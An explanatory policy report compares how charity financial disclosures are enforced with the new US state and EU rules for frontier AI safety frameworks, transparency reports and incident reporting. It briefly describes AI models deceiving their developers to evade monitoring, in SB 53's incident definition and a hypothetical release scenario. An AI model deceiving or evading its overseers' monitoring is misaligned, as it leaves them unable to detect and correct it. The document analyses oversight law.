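The 2025 increase followed a long decline. The IRS still examined only about a third as many of these returns in 2025 as in 2016, a figure calculated by compounding the yearly changes that Fox Rothschild lists. The increase may also have little to do with overhead figures. Fox Rothschild writes that the administration's public statements suggest a focus on left-leaning organisations and groups founded by political adversaries.

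The IRS does little to screen new charities. MinistryWatch reports that in 2024 the IRS approved 113,312 applications and denied 74, although applicants withdrew or failed to complete many others. Marcus Owens, a former head of the IRS division for exempt organisations, called prosecution for false filings "rare or nonexistent", according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

State charity offices are the other main enforcers. In 2006, Keating and colleagues counted 39 states that required charities to register before asking for donations. Of these, 22 made professional fundraisers report on their campaigns, and ten put those reports online. Owens said that some states review the financial data they receive fairly aggressively, while others throw the reports away.

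California's attorney general has some of the broadest powers. *Catholic Medical Mission Board v. Attorney General of the State of California* (2025), an appeal court opinion published by FindLaw, explains that the attorney general can fine a charity, suspend its registration or seek a court injunction. A 2012 law also lets the attorney general, without going to court first, order a charity to stop what it is doing. Legislators wanted the office to treat a missing or incomplete financial report as a warning that someone might be diverting the charity's money.

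### What reporters found in the same records

In a year-long investigation for the Tampa Bay Times and the Center for Investigative Reporting, Hundley and Taggart started with about 5,800 charities that reported paying professional fundraisers. They used campaign reports from California, Florida and New York to identify charities that consistently kept less than 33 cents of each dollar raised. They then went through ten years of tax returns and ranked the 50 charities that had paid their fundraisers the most. Together, these 50 had raised $1.35 billion through fundraisers and spent $49 million, or 3.6%, on direct cash aid.

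The reporters left donated goods and the cost of educational campaigns out of their total for that aid, because charities can easily use both to mask fundraising costs. Both count as program spending on Form 990. The reporters therefore learned more from the returns than a donor would from the program ratio, but they had to know which lines to distrust. They also found that some returns were missing, incomplete or obviously wrong.

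Publicity alone sometimes led a charity to change. The American Breast Cancer Foundation paid about $18 million over eight years to a telemarketing company owned by its president's son. After news coverage of the payments in 2010, the president left and the charity stopped using telemarketers.

### Cancer Fund of America

Two of the 50 charities became defendants in one of the largest charity fraud cases in US history. In May 2015, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, joined all 50 states and the District of Columbia in suing Cancer Fund of America and three related charities. They alleged that one family and its associates ran the charities for their own profit (FTC, 2015). The charities raised more than $187 million between 2008 and 2012 and spent less than 3% of it on cash aid and goods for cancer patients in the United States.

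Their tax returns looked much better because they counted shipments of medicine to developing countries that a broker had offered them a part in. For a 2011 shipment to Guatemala, Cancer Fund paid the broker $50,550 and reported more than $8 million in donations received and the same amount in program spending. Each dollar it paid the broker therefore added about $160 to its reported program spending. According to the complaint, the charities often did not legally own the goods and should not have counted them.

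Over five years, such shipments added $223 million to the charities' reported program spending and raised their combined program ratio from 20.7% to 61.5%. Those percentages imply that the shipments raised total reported spending from about $210 million to $433 million, and the part counted as programs from $44 million to $267 million. State regulators and watchdogs used the inflated figures when assessing the charities.

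But the returns also contained evidence against them. In a declaration included in the FTC's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2015), an investigator added up figures for Cancer Fund and Cancer Support Services, the affiliate that ran its call centre.

| 2008–2012 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions, including donated goods | $149.7 million |
| Donations from the public | $75.8 million |
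| Reported fundraising costs | $57.1 million |
| Aid to organisations outside the US | $62.1 million |
| Cash and goods for people and groups in the US | $2.1 million |

The charities reported their high fundraising costs but made them look smaller by inflating total contributions. The costs were 38% of that total but 75% of what the public gave. A careful reader might also have wondered why a charity for American cancer patients reported sending so much of its aid abroad.

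Investigators needed records that no tax return contains to prove that the shipments were meant to improve the figures. Minutes of a Cancer Fund board meeting recorded the plan to offset fundraising costs with shipments, and a presentation to the board described them as "very beneficial to boost CFA's program service percentages". The broker had used form letters and stored signatures to produce thank-you letters from foreign recipients. In March 2013, in response to written questions from the FTC, Cancer Fund provided a list of everyone who had received cash from it. The investigator counted 113 people in five years.

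Connecticut sued Cancer Fund in 1989, 26 years before the joint complaint of 2015. Pennsylvania, New York, Vermont, Massachusetts and Georgia had also brought actions by 2007. Some of these early cases already concerned the value of donated goods. In 2010, Virginia joined the investigation that led to the joint complaint. The charities took in an average of $37 million a year between 2008 and 2012, so the delay was expensive for donors.

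It isn't clear whether a tax return prompted the investigation. At the press conference, officials declined to say what had first made them suspicious (FTC, 2015). A Forbes reporter told them that most of the complaint had been in the news for years and asked why the FTC had not acted alone. Jessica Rich, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, replied that news reports sometimes prompt an inquiry but that a joint case could close the charities and ban their managers. The earlier suits support her point, since none had put Cancer Fund out of business, but they don't explain why the authorities needed every state.

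Lack of money was part of the problem. South Carolina's secretary of state said that his small office had put three of the charities on its annual list of "Scrooge" organisations but needed help to take them to court. Art Taylor of the Better Business Bureau's Wise Giving Alliance said that charity regulators "operate on a shoestring". The FTC also faced a legal obstacle. The law generally does not let it sue genuine nonprofits, so it had to argue that the charities were really run for profit.

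Taylor's organisation had a simpler warning sign than anything on the returns. It had asked the charities for information for years, and at least two had never replied, so it marked them as refusing to disclose. Donors who avoided them for that reason were doing what the theory of unravelling says buyers should do when a seller stays silent, though the official filings could have reassured anyone who checked them.

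Two of the charities agreed to close when the authorities filed the complaint, and the other two settled in March 2016. The managers accepted bans from charity work. The final settlement imposed a judgment of $75.8 million, but the FTC agreed to suspend it against Cancer Fund's president once he gave up certain personal assets. Enforcement stopped the fraud, but donors got nothing back because the charities had spent most of the money.

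### Medicines and the 95% claim

California's case over donated medicines involved charities that did real work, and it went much worse for the authorities. In 2018 the attorney general ordered Food for the Poor, the Catholic Medical Mission Board (CMMB) and MAP International to stop making certain claims to donors, according to The NonProfit Times' *Charities Get Cease And Desist From California AG*. Food for the Poor and CMMB went to court together.

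The attorney general objected that the charities valued medicines at US prices although the manufacturers did not allow them to distribute the medicines in the United States. International prices were lower, so the charities' income and program spending looked larger than they should have. The attorney general also objected that the charities used these goods to make misleading claims about cash. Food for the Poor told donors that more than 95% of all donations went directly to programs for the poor, but the attorney general calculated that only about 67% of cash donations had gone to direct aid in 2015.

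Both percentages can be correct. Donated goods made up 85% to 90% of Food for the Poor's revenue. If a charity receives $87.50 in medicine and $12.50 in cash, sends all the medicine abroad and spends 67% of the cash on aid, its overhead is about $4.10 out of $100 and its program ratio is almost 96%. But 33 cents of every dollar given in cash still goes to overhead, because the charity must pay for staff and postage in cash.

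A return that lists donated goods separately from cash gives an investigator a reason to ask about those goods. It does not show that a manufacturer has barred a drug from the US market, or what a fundraising letter told donors. The attorney general had to investigate and use the charities' solicitations to make the case.

An administrative law judge rejected the complaint about prices, finding that the charities had followed accepted accounting principles. But the judge found their claims to donors deceptive and upheld fines of $1,088,000 for Food for the Poor and $409,575 for CMMB. In 2021 a trial court agreed that the evidence supported the finding of deception but cancelled the fines because the legal provisions behind them violated the First Amendment. It held that the power to order a charity to stop making a statement was a prior restraint on speech, and that the ban on deceptive solicitations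 was too broad.

Food For The Poor told supporters in *Judge's Decision Negates $1 Million Fine* that the judge had confirmed its solicitations were not false. CMMB (2021) announced that the court had found its solicitations truthful, and also mentioned its four-star rating from Charity Navigator, with a score of 97.9 out of 100. The appeal court's account of the ruling is more reliable, and it contradicts both charities' accounts.

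In March 2025, seven years after the original orders, the appeal court cancelled the injunctions that barred the attorney general from enforcing the two provisions. It ruled that the charities had not properly asked for the injunctions or shown that they needed them, and sent the question of whether to grant them back to the trial court. The attorney general did not appeal against the constitutional rulings. The office can still order a charity to stop if it files a false report or none at all, but can no longer do so over what the charity tells donors.

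The orders had some effect anyway. Both charities say they changed their solicitations soon after the attorney general objected, and Food for the Poor replaced its percentages with statements about impact. Donors therefore stopped seeing the misleading claim years before the litigation ended, though neither charity had paid a fine that was upheld.

### What a state may make a charity say

The First Amendment limited disclosure laws long before the California case. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell people, before asking for money, what share of their recent collections had gone to charity. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck this down as compelled speech. The justices accepted that donors have an interest in the figure, but thought the rule would often end a conversation before the fundraiser could explain the costs. Costs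 may be high because a cause is small or unpopular, or because a campaign is meant to inform people as well as collect money. The Court said a state could publish the fundraisers' financial reports itself and prosecute fraud.

*Riley* largely explains why charity disclosure works so differently from a hygiene grade in a restaurant window. Under the ruling, a state may collect facts about a fundraiser's costs and publish them online, but it cannot make the fundraiser disclose them on the telephone, where many donors decide whether to give.

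In *Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed Illinois to sue a fundraising company for fraud. The company raised money for Vietnam veterans and kept 85 cents of each dollar, and the state alleged that its callers had led donors to believe a significant share would reach the veterans. But the Court refused to treat high fundraising costs as fraud in themselves, as Keating and colleagues note. A fundraiser who keeps 85% without saying so is therefore much safer from a fraud suit than one who keeps 50% and claims to keep 10%. VietNow, the charity in the case, was on Hundley and Taggart's list of the 50 worst charities a decade later.

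Under *Madigan*, an honest tax return can be useful evidence, because investigators can compare it with what callers told donors. The FTC and several states did this in a later suit against Women's Cancer Fund, citing its tax filings to dispute its fundraisers' claim that gifts would help patients with basic living expenses. In the earlier Cancer Fund of America case, the authorities had to disprove the filings as well as the fundraisers' claims.

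States also face limits on what they may collect for their own use. California used to require charities to file the names of their major donors with the state, as they already did with the IRS. According to Steptoe's *Supreme Court Strikes Down California Donor Disclosure Rules for Charities*, the Court struck down this rule in 2021 because it burdened donors' freedom of association and was not tailored closely enough to preventing fraud. The trial judge had found no concrete instance in which having the names before an investigation began had helped the state's investigators. A regulator defending a reporting duty in court may need to show that someone uses the reports.

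### Whether reporting laws reduce wrongdoing

State regulators had disciplined 39 of the 50 charities on Hundley and Taggart's list, some as many as seven times. The Association for Firefighters and Paramedics paid $100,000 in 2010 to settle a suit in which California accused it of lying to donors. The next year it raised $1.2 million, and its fundraisers kept nearly 90%. A charity can easily treat a penalty of that size as a business expense. We can't tell from the list how often discipline works, though, because a charity that reformed or closed after its first penalty would be less likely to appear on it.

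Comparisons across many charities are more encouraging. Keating and colleagues cite work by Mihir Desai and Robert Yetman as evidence that nonprofits misreport less when someone monitors them. Similarly, Yetman and Yetman found that charities reported program spending more accurately where regulators exercised more oversight. States that regulate charities closely may differ in other ways, so neither result proves that the laws caused the more accurate reporting.

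Some of the best evidence for disclosure comes from a Form 990 question about diverted assets. Since the IRS redesigned the form for 2008, charities have had to say whether they discovered a significant diversion of their assets during the year, such as theft or embezzlement. A diversion is significant if it exceeds $250,000, 5% of the charity's receipts, or 5% of its assets, whichever is least. Charities that answer yes have to explain what happened.

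In 2013 The Washington Post used the answers to identify more than 1,000 organisations that had reported a diversion. One of them, the American Legacy Foundation, had described its loss only as more than $250,000, but the newspaper reported an estimated loss of $3.4 million. Erica Harris, Christine Petrovits and Michelle Yetman also used the answers in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (2017) to study which charities suffer such losses. They found that diversions were less likely at charities that had audits, were monitored by lenders or government funders, and kept management in-house.

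Harris and colleagues found that audited charities reported fewer diversions than unaudited ones. Better detection cannot explain this, because auditors sometimes uncover theft, which would increase the number of diversions that audited charities report. This makes the result more convincing as evidence that audits prevent theft, although well-run charities may simply be more likely to have an audit.

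The question probably works because it is about a definite event, and because the charity is often the victim. A manager who has caught a dishonest bookkeeper has less to lose by answering truthfully than a manager whose overhead is too high. The question is much less useful when the people who sign the return are taking the money. Investigators of those cases still need a former employee, a subpoena or a second set of records.

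## What must AI companies publish, and who checks it?

The IRS designed the Form 990 that charities fill in, whereas AI companies developed their own safety reports over several years before legislators made them compulsory.

### From voluntary documents to legal duties

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 to show how well a model worked for different groups of people. As models became more capable, OpenAI and other developers began to publish system cards too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to also publish frontier safety frameworks, though a company that broke its commitments risked only criticism. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts 20 signatories and places the Seoul commitments among the lightest of the nine.

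SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law, went much further. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and put duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned a report on alternatives. The report favoured transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires transparency and protects whistleblowers. Legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the bill reached Newsom.

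According to CSIS, the most burdensome state proposals failed, while those that matched existing industry practice became law. SB 53 therefore required little that the most careful developers were not already doing. The legislators were concerned about the other developers, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes a finding that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient to protect the public.

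### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning those that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

According to Epoch AI estimates cited by CSIS, only three models were above that threshold in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Outsiders have to estimate because developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model. A reader who finds no report for a new model therefore can't tell whether the company broke the law or the model fell below the threshold. That weakens the pressure to disclose, which depends on readers knowing when a report is missing. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by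 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can check who is covered.

The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes, for example, a model that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time.

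Large developers must publish a frontier safety framework that covers ten topics. These include how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does if they have, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine what the model produces). The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

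Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this is enough. The law does not require third-party evaluation, so a company could comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators.

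Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. California's public records law does not apply to the summaries or the incident reports. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report on incidents, using only anonymised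 and aggregated information.

The definition of an incident is narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. One type of incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer has to judge whether the increase is material.

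SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. The company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The Cancer Fund and telemarketing cases depended on records that charities did not file, and employees who can describe an AI company's unpublished records may be the best check SB 53 provides. Engineers outside the risk team have to rely on California's general whistleblower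 law.

### A standard that each company writes for itself

Under SB 53, a company that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. This is the law's most unusual part, because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty without officials having to decide what a safe model is. A company can also face penalties under the same clause for missing documents, unreported incidents, and materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

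The arrangement also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons, while another promises only to consult outside experts where appropriate. If both release a model without any outside test, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The developer that promised more faces more legal risk, much as a charity that reports its fundraising costs honestly looks worse than one that hides them. Public criticism of weak frameworks may push companies to promise more, and the duty to justify changes lets the public see when a company weakens its commitments. But the company may publish its justification after the change has taken effect, and no official has to accept it.

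SB 53 doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. A company could report a serious catastrophic risk and release the model the same day without breaching SB 53, if the company's own framework allowed it. California's attorney general can suspend a charity's registration or order it to stop certain conduct, but SB 53's remedy against a developer that breaks its disclosure duties is a civil penalty.

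SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is less than a day's revenue. California fined the charity Food for the Poor slightly more, though a court later cancelled the fine. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must publish a transparency report but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't. Several violations could add up to a larger penalty, and a public lawsuit might harm a company more than the fine.

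### New York and Illinois

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, it required an annual independent audit and prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments in March 2026 removed the audit, the prohibition and the whistleblower protections, and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audit to months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

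New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements for a framework and transparency report closely follow California's, but developers have 72 hours to report most critical incidents instead of 15 days. New York will also have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, which can write further reporting rules and charge large developers for its running costs. Charity regulators rarely have such secure funding. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) argues that New York could pass confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

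Illinois kept the audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act in July 2026 with the support of OpenAI, which called it one of the strongest frontier safety laws in the country, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or an audit until 2028.

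According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law is the first in the US to require outside audits of large AI developers. Each year, a developer must hire an auditor who has experience in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may ban note-taking or require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

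The auditor checks whether the company complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. A company with an undemanding framework could pass without its model being any safer. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and although it is not allowed to tie the fee to the result, an auditor who wants the job again next year has a reason to be lenient. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits.

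### Europe and the US federal government

The European Union's AI Act puts its main safety duties on companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By Epoch AI's count, about eighteen models exceeded that threshold in May 2026, compared with three covered by California's law. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. The code covers more dangers than the state laws, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

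Under the Code, developers send their framework and a safety report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code also requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer can't find suitable experts. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. A company that gives it false information in response to a formal request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

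In Europe, the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that it is unclear which incidents the duty covers. The institute suggests that this uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

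The US federal scheme is voluntary. It rests on a June 2026 executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Participating companies give the government access to their models before release. Five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also have testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. In early November 2026 the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information, so outsiders can't tell what tests a model has to pass or what happens if it fails. The White House and leading AI companies also published a voluntary Joint Commitment in October. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves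 important questions open.

| Rules | Who sees the reports | Who verifies them | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Public: framework and transparency report. State: incidents and internal-use risks | No required audit; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | No required audit; a new state office can add rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
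| Illinois, from January 2027 (framework and audit from 2028) | Much the same, plus a public, redacted audit report | An independent auditor hired by the developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Mainly the AI Office; some public summaries | The AI Office, and outside evaluators with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for false answers to formal requests |
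| US federal voluntary scheme | Federal government | Federal testers | No published penalty |

### One release, step by step

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue releases a new frontier model in the United States and Europe on Monday 1 March 2027. The developer has signed the EU Code and joined the federal scheme, and its framework has been on its website since 2026. At noon on 5 April, its staff discover that the model has been deceiving the company's monitoring software in a way that meets the legal definition of a critical incident, but nobody is in immediate danger. On 1 May, the company loosens its framework.

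| When | What the developer does | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Gives federal testers access to the model | Federal government |
| Around release | Sends a safety report on the model | EU AI Office |
| By 1 March | Publishes a system card with summaries of its risk assessments | Everyone |
| End of March | Sends a quarterly summary of risks from internal use | Authorities in the three states |
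| By noon on 8 April | Reports the incident | New York and Illinois authorities |
| By 20 April | Reports the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| By 31 May | Publishes the new framework and a justification | Everyone |

A customer who reads the system card in late April learns nothing about the deception. SB 53 does not require the company to update the card when new evidence appears, unless it releases a new or substantially modified model. The incident might first appear in California's annual report in January 2028, which would not name the company. The company could announce the incident sooner, and the state could pass the incident report to other agencies or the legislature.

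The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident report, but SB 53 does not require any official to read the system card, repeat any of its tests, or compare it with the company's internal results. An Illinois auditor can do some of this, but not before 2028.

### The case for trusting first

The strongest argument for SB 53 is that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that officials may lock in bad policies by acting too early or leave the public exposed by waiting. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, which officials can use to write better rules later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, similarly calls mandated transparency the right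 starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

SB 53 could be useful if it helps a few officials learn which precautions work, even if few members of the public read system cards and no customer changes supplier. There are so few developers that a small team could read every report, which the IRS can't do with charity returns. But officials need evidence good enough to learn from, and a company's summary of its own test may not provide it.

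Ziosi and colleagues say the approach lets government bodies verify companies' claims, but they also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 supports their concern. It specifies in some detail what companies must disclose but does not establish routine inspections or independent tests, so verification depends on an employee coming forward, an outsider noticing a contradiction, or the attorney general deciding to investigate.

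Critics think that is too little. According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped to write the EU Code, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework". Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, in which companies disclose and the public judges. Securities regulation also requires public companies to have their accounts audited and lets investors sue over false statements. California's SB 53 requires no audit and gives customers no right to sue over a false safety report.

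Audits would not be enough if nobody could act on their findings. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts a role for private auditors but argues that the government must approve them and keep the power to step in when they fail. This fits the evidence from charities, where audits reduced some errors but missed others, and it took regulators to close Cancer Fund of America.

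Congress may decide how many of these state requirements remain in force. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require frameworks and transparency reports closely resembling those required by the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois will let developers follow a federal standard instead of its own only if the federal standard includes audits at least as rigorous. But the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, and a federal law that did so could eliminate the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

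## How complete and accurate are AI safety reports?

Researchers could show that charities misreport because they found other records of the same spending, such as the reports telemarketers file with states. Outsiders rarely have a second record of what happened inside an AI company, so they know more about what developers leave out of their safety reports than about whether the reports are accurate. One evaluator, however, has compared a public report with its private version.

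### What developers leave out

Developers left gaps in their documentation before SB 53 took effect. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards and found that developers had filled them in unevenly.

An annual index measures what the larger companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products are built on. Each company could earn one point on each of 100 indicators, such as how much computing power it used for the final training run, which outsiders tested the model before release, and what risk thresholds it has set. The researchers asked each company for a report on its own practices, searched for the information themselves if it did not send one, and discussed the results with the companies.

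The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. In 2025 IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The 17-point fall is a poor measure of how much disclosure declined, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators. A company that published the same information in both years could have lost points. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, which pulled the average down. In 2024 every company had to submit a report, and these reports contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but some of that drop may have occurred only because it stopped submitting a report.

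At least some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, and new indicators cannot explain that.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Donors who check only whether a charity's overhead is below some limit give its managers a similar incentive. Another possible explanation is that the companies with the most advanced models have the most to lose by revealing how they built them. IBM and the other top scorers sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for more documentation.

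A low score does not necessarily mean a poor safety report, because only 15 of the 100 indicators are about risks and the measures to reduce them. Another 34 cover the data, energy and other resources that go into a model. The findings on testing are more relevant to safety. Most companies published test results, but many gave too little detail about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. If a model was trained on the questions in a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests, it may look safer than it is.

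### Promises that change without notice

Under SB 53 a large developer must follow its own safety framework, so the wording of the framework determines what the law requires. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute studied how developers change that wording and whether they tell readers. Zhu collected the frameworks of twelve developers and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which came from seven of them. The comparison covered 710 commitments and had four steps:

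1. Find each commitment in the earlier version, such as a promise to test for a particular danger, and look for its counterpart in the later one.
2. Record whether the developer kept the commitment, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Record new commitments as additions.
3. Count a change as material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or what happens after a given test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not.
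4. Read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and ask whether it would tell a reader that this commitment had changed and in which direction.

Zhu codes a change as announced if the answer to the last question is yes, as partly announced if the developer mentioned the general area but not what happened to the commitment, and as silent otherwise. The strict test counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient test does not.

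| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | What the developer told readers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Not to release a model that reaches the "high" risk threshold | Release is possible if safeguards reduce the risk enough | The changelog states the change | Announced |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example | The same threshold, without a number | It had "sharpened" its definitions | Partly announced |
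| OpenAI | To continue to enable outside research and government access | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Nothing in a twelve-item changelog | Silent |

Developers published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They did not clearly announce 252 of these, or 64%. They did not mention 118, or 30%, even in general terms.

Both percentages exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. Half of those changes came in June 2026, after SB 53 had begun requiring large developers to publish a justification for material changes.

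Zhu also found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If the 173 commitments that developers added are included as improvements, the share falls to about 48% of all material changes. Zhu also counts a commitment as weakened if the developer loosened it in one respect and tightened it in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

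Developers were vaguer about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict test, they failed to announce 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. On the lenient test, the difference almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Developers often said they had changed something in an area without saying they had relaxed a commitment.

Longer explanations did not help much. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy, its largest revision, and explained why it was giving up promises such as pausing training under certain conditions. It still did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote only 358 words and had the best result of the eight, with 48% of changes silent on the strict test.

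A marked-up copy that shows every edit solves most of the problem. Anthropic has published one for each of five other revisions, and Zhu checked one of these copies in full. It showed all five material changes, but someone who read only the changelog and version history would have missed two of them. The copy did not mark which edits were material.

SB 53 has brought no visible improvement. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect, but the lack of improvement makes sense because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed.

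Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, and also wrote the coding rules and expected to find silent changes. Language models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks. All were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. The models agreed well on whether a change was material but less well on whether a company had announced it. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% and the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so the lenient rate is less reliable. The strict rate falls to 49% if Zhu counts sections instead of individual commitments.

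These problems affect the percentages more than the examples, because Zhu quotes both versions of each commitment and anyone can compare them. The study does not show that companies hid changes on purpose. An employee writing a changelog may describe only the parts of the revision that seemed most important.

### The missing risk tiers

A developer can also keep its framework unchanged but publish reports that do not match it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, says OpenAI has done this. It accuses the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

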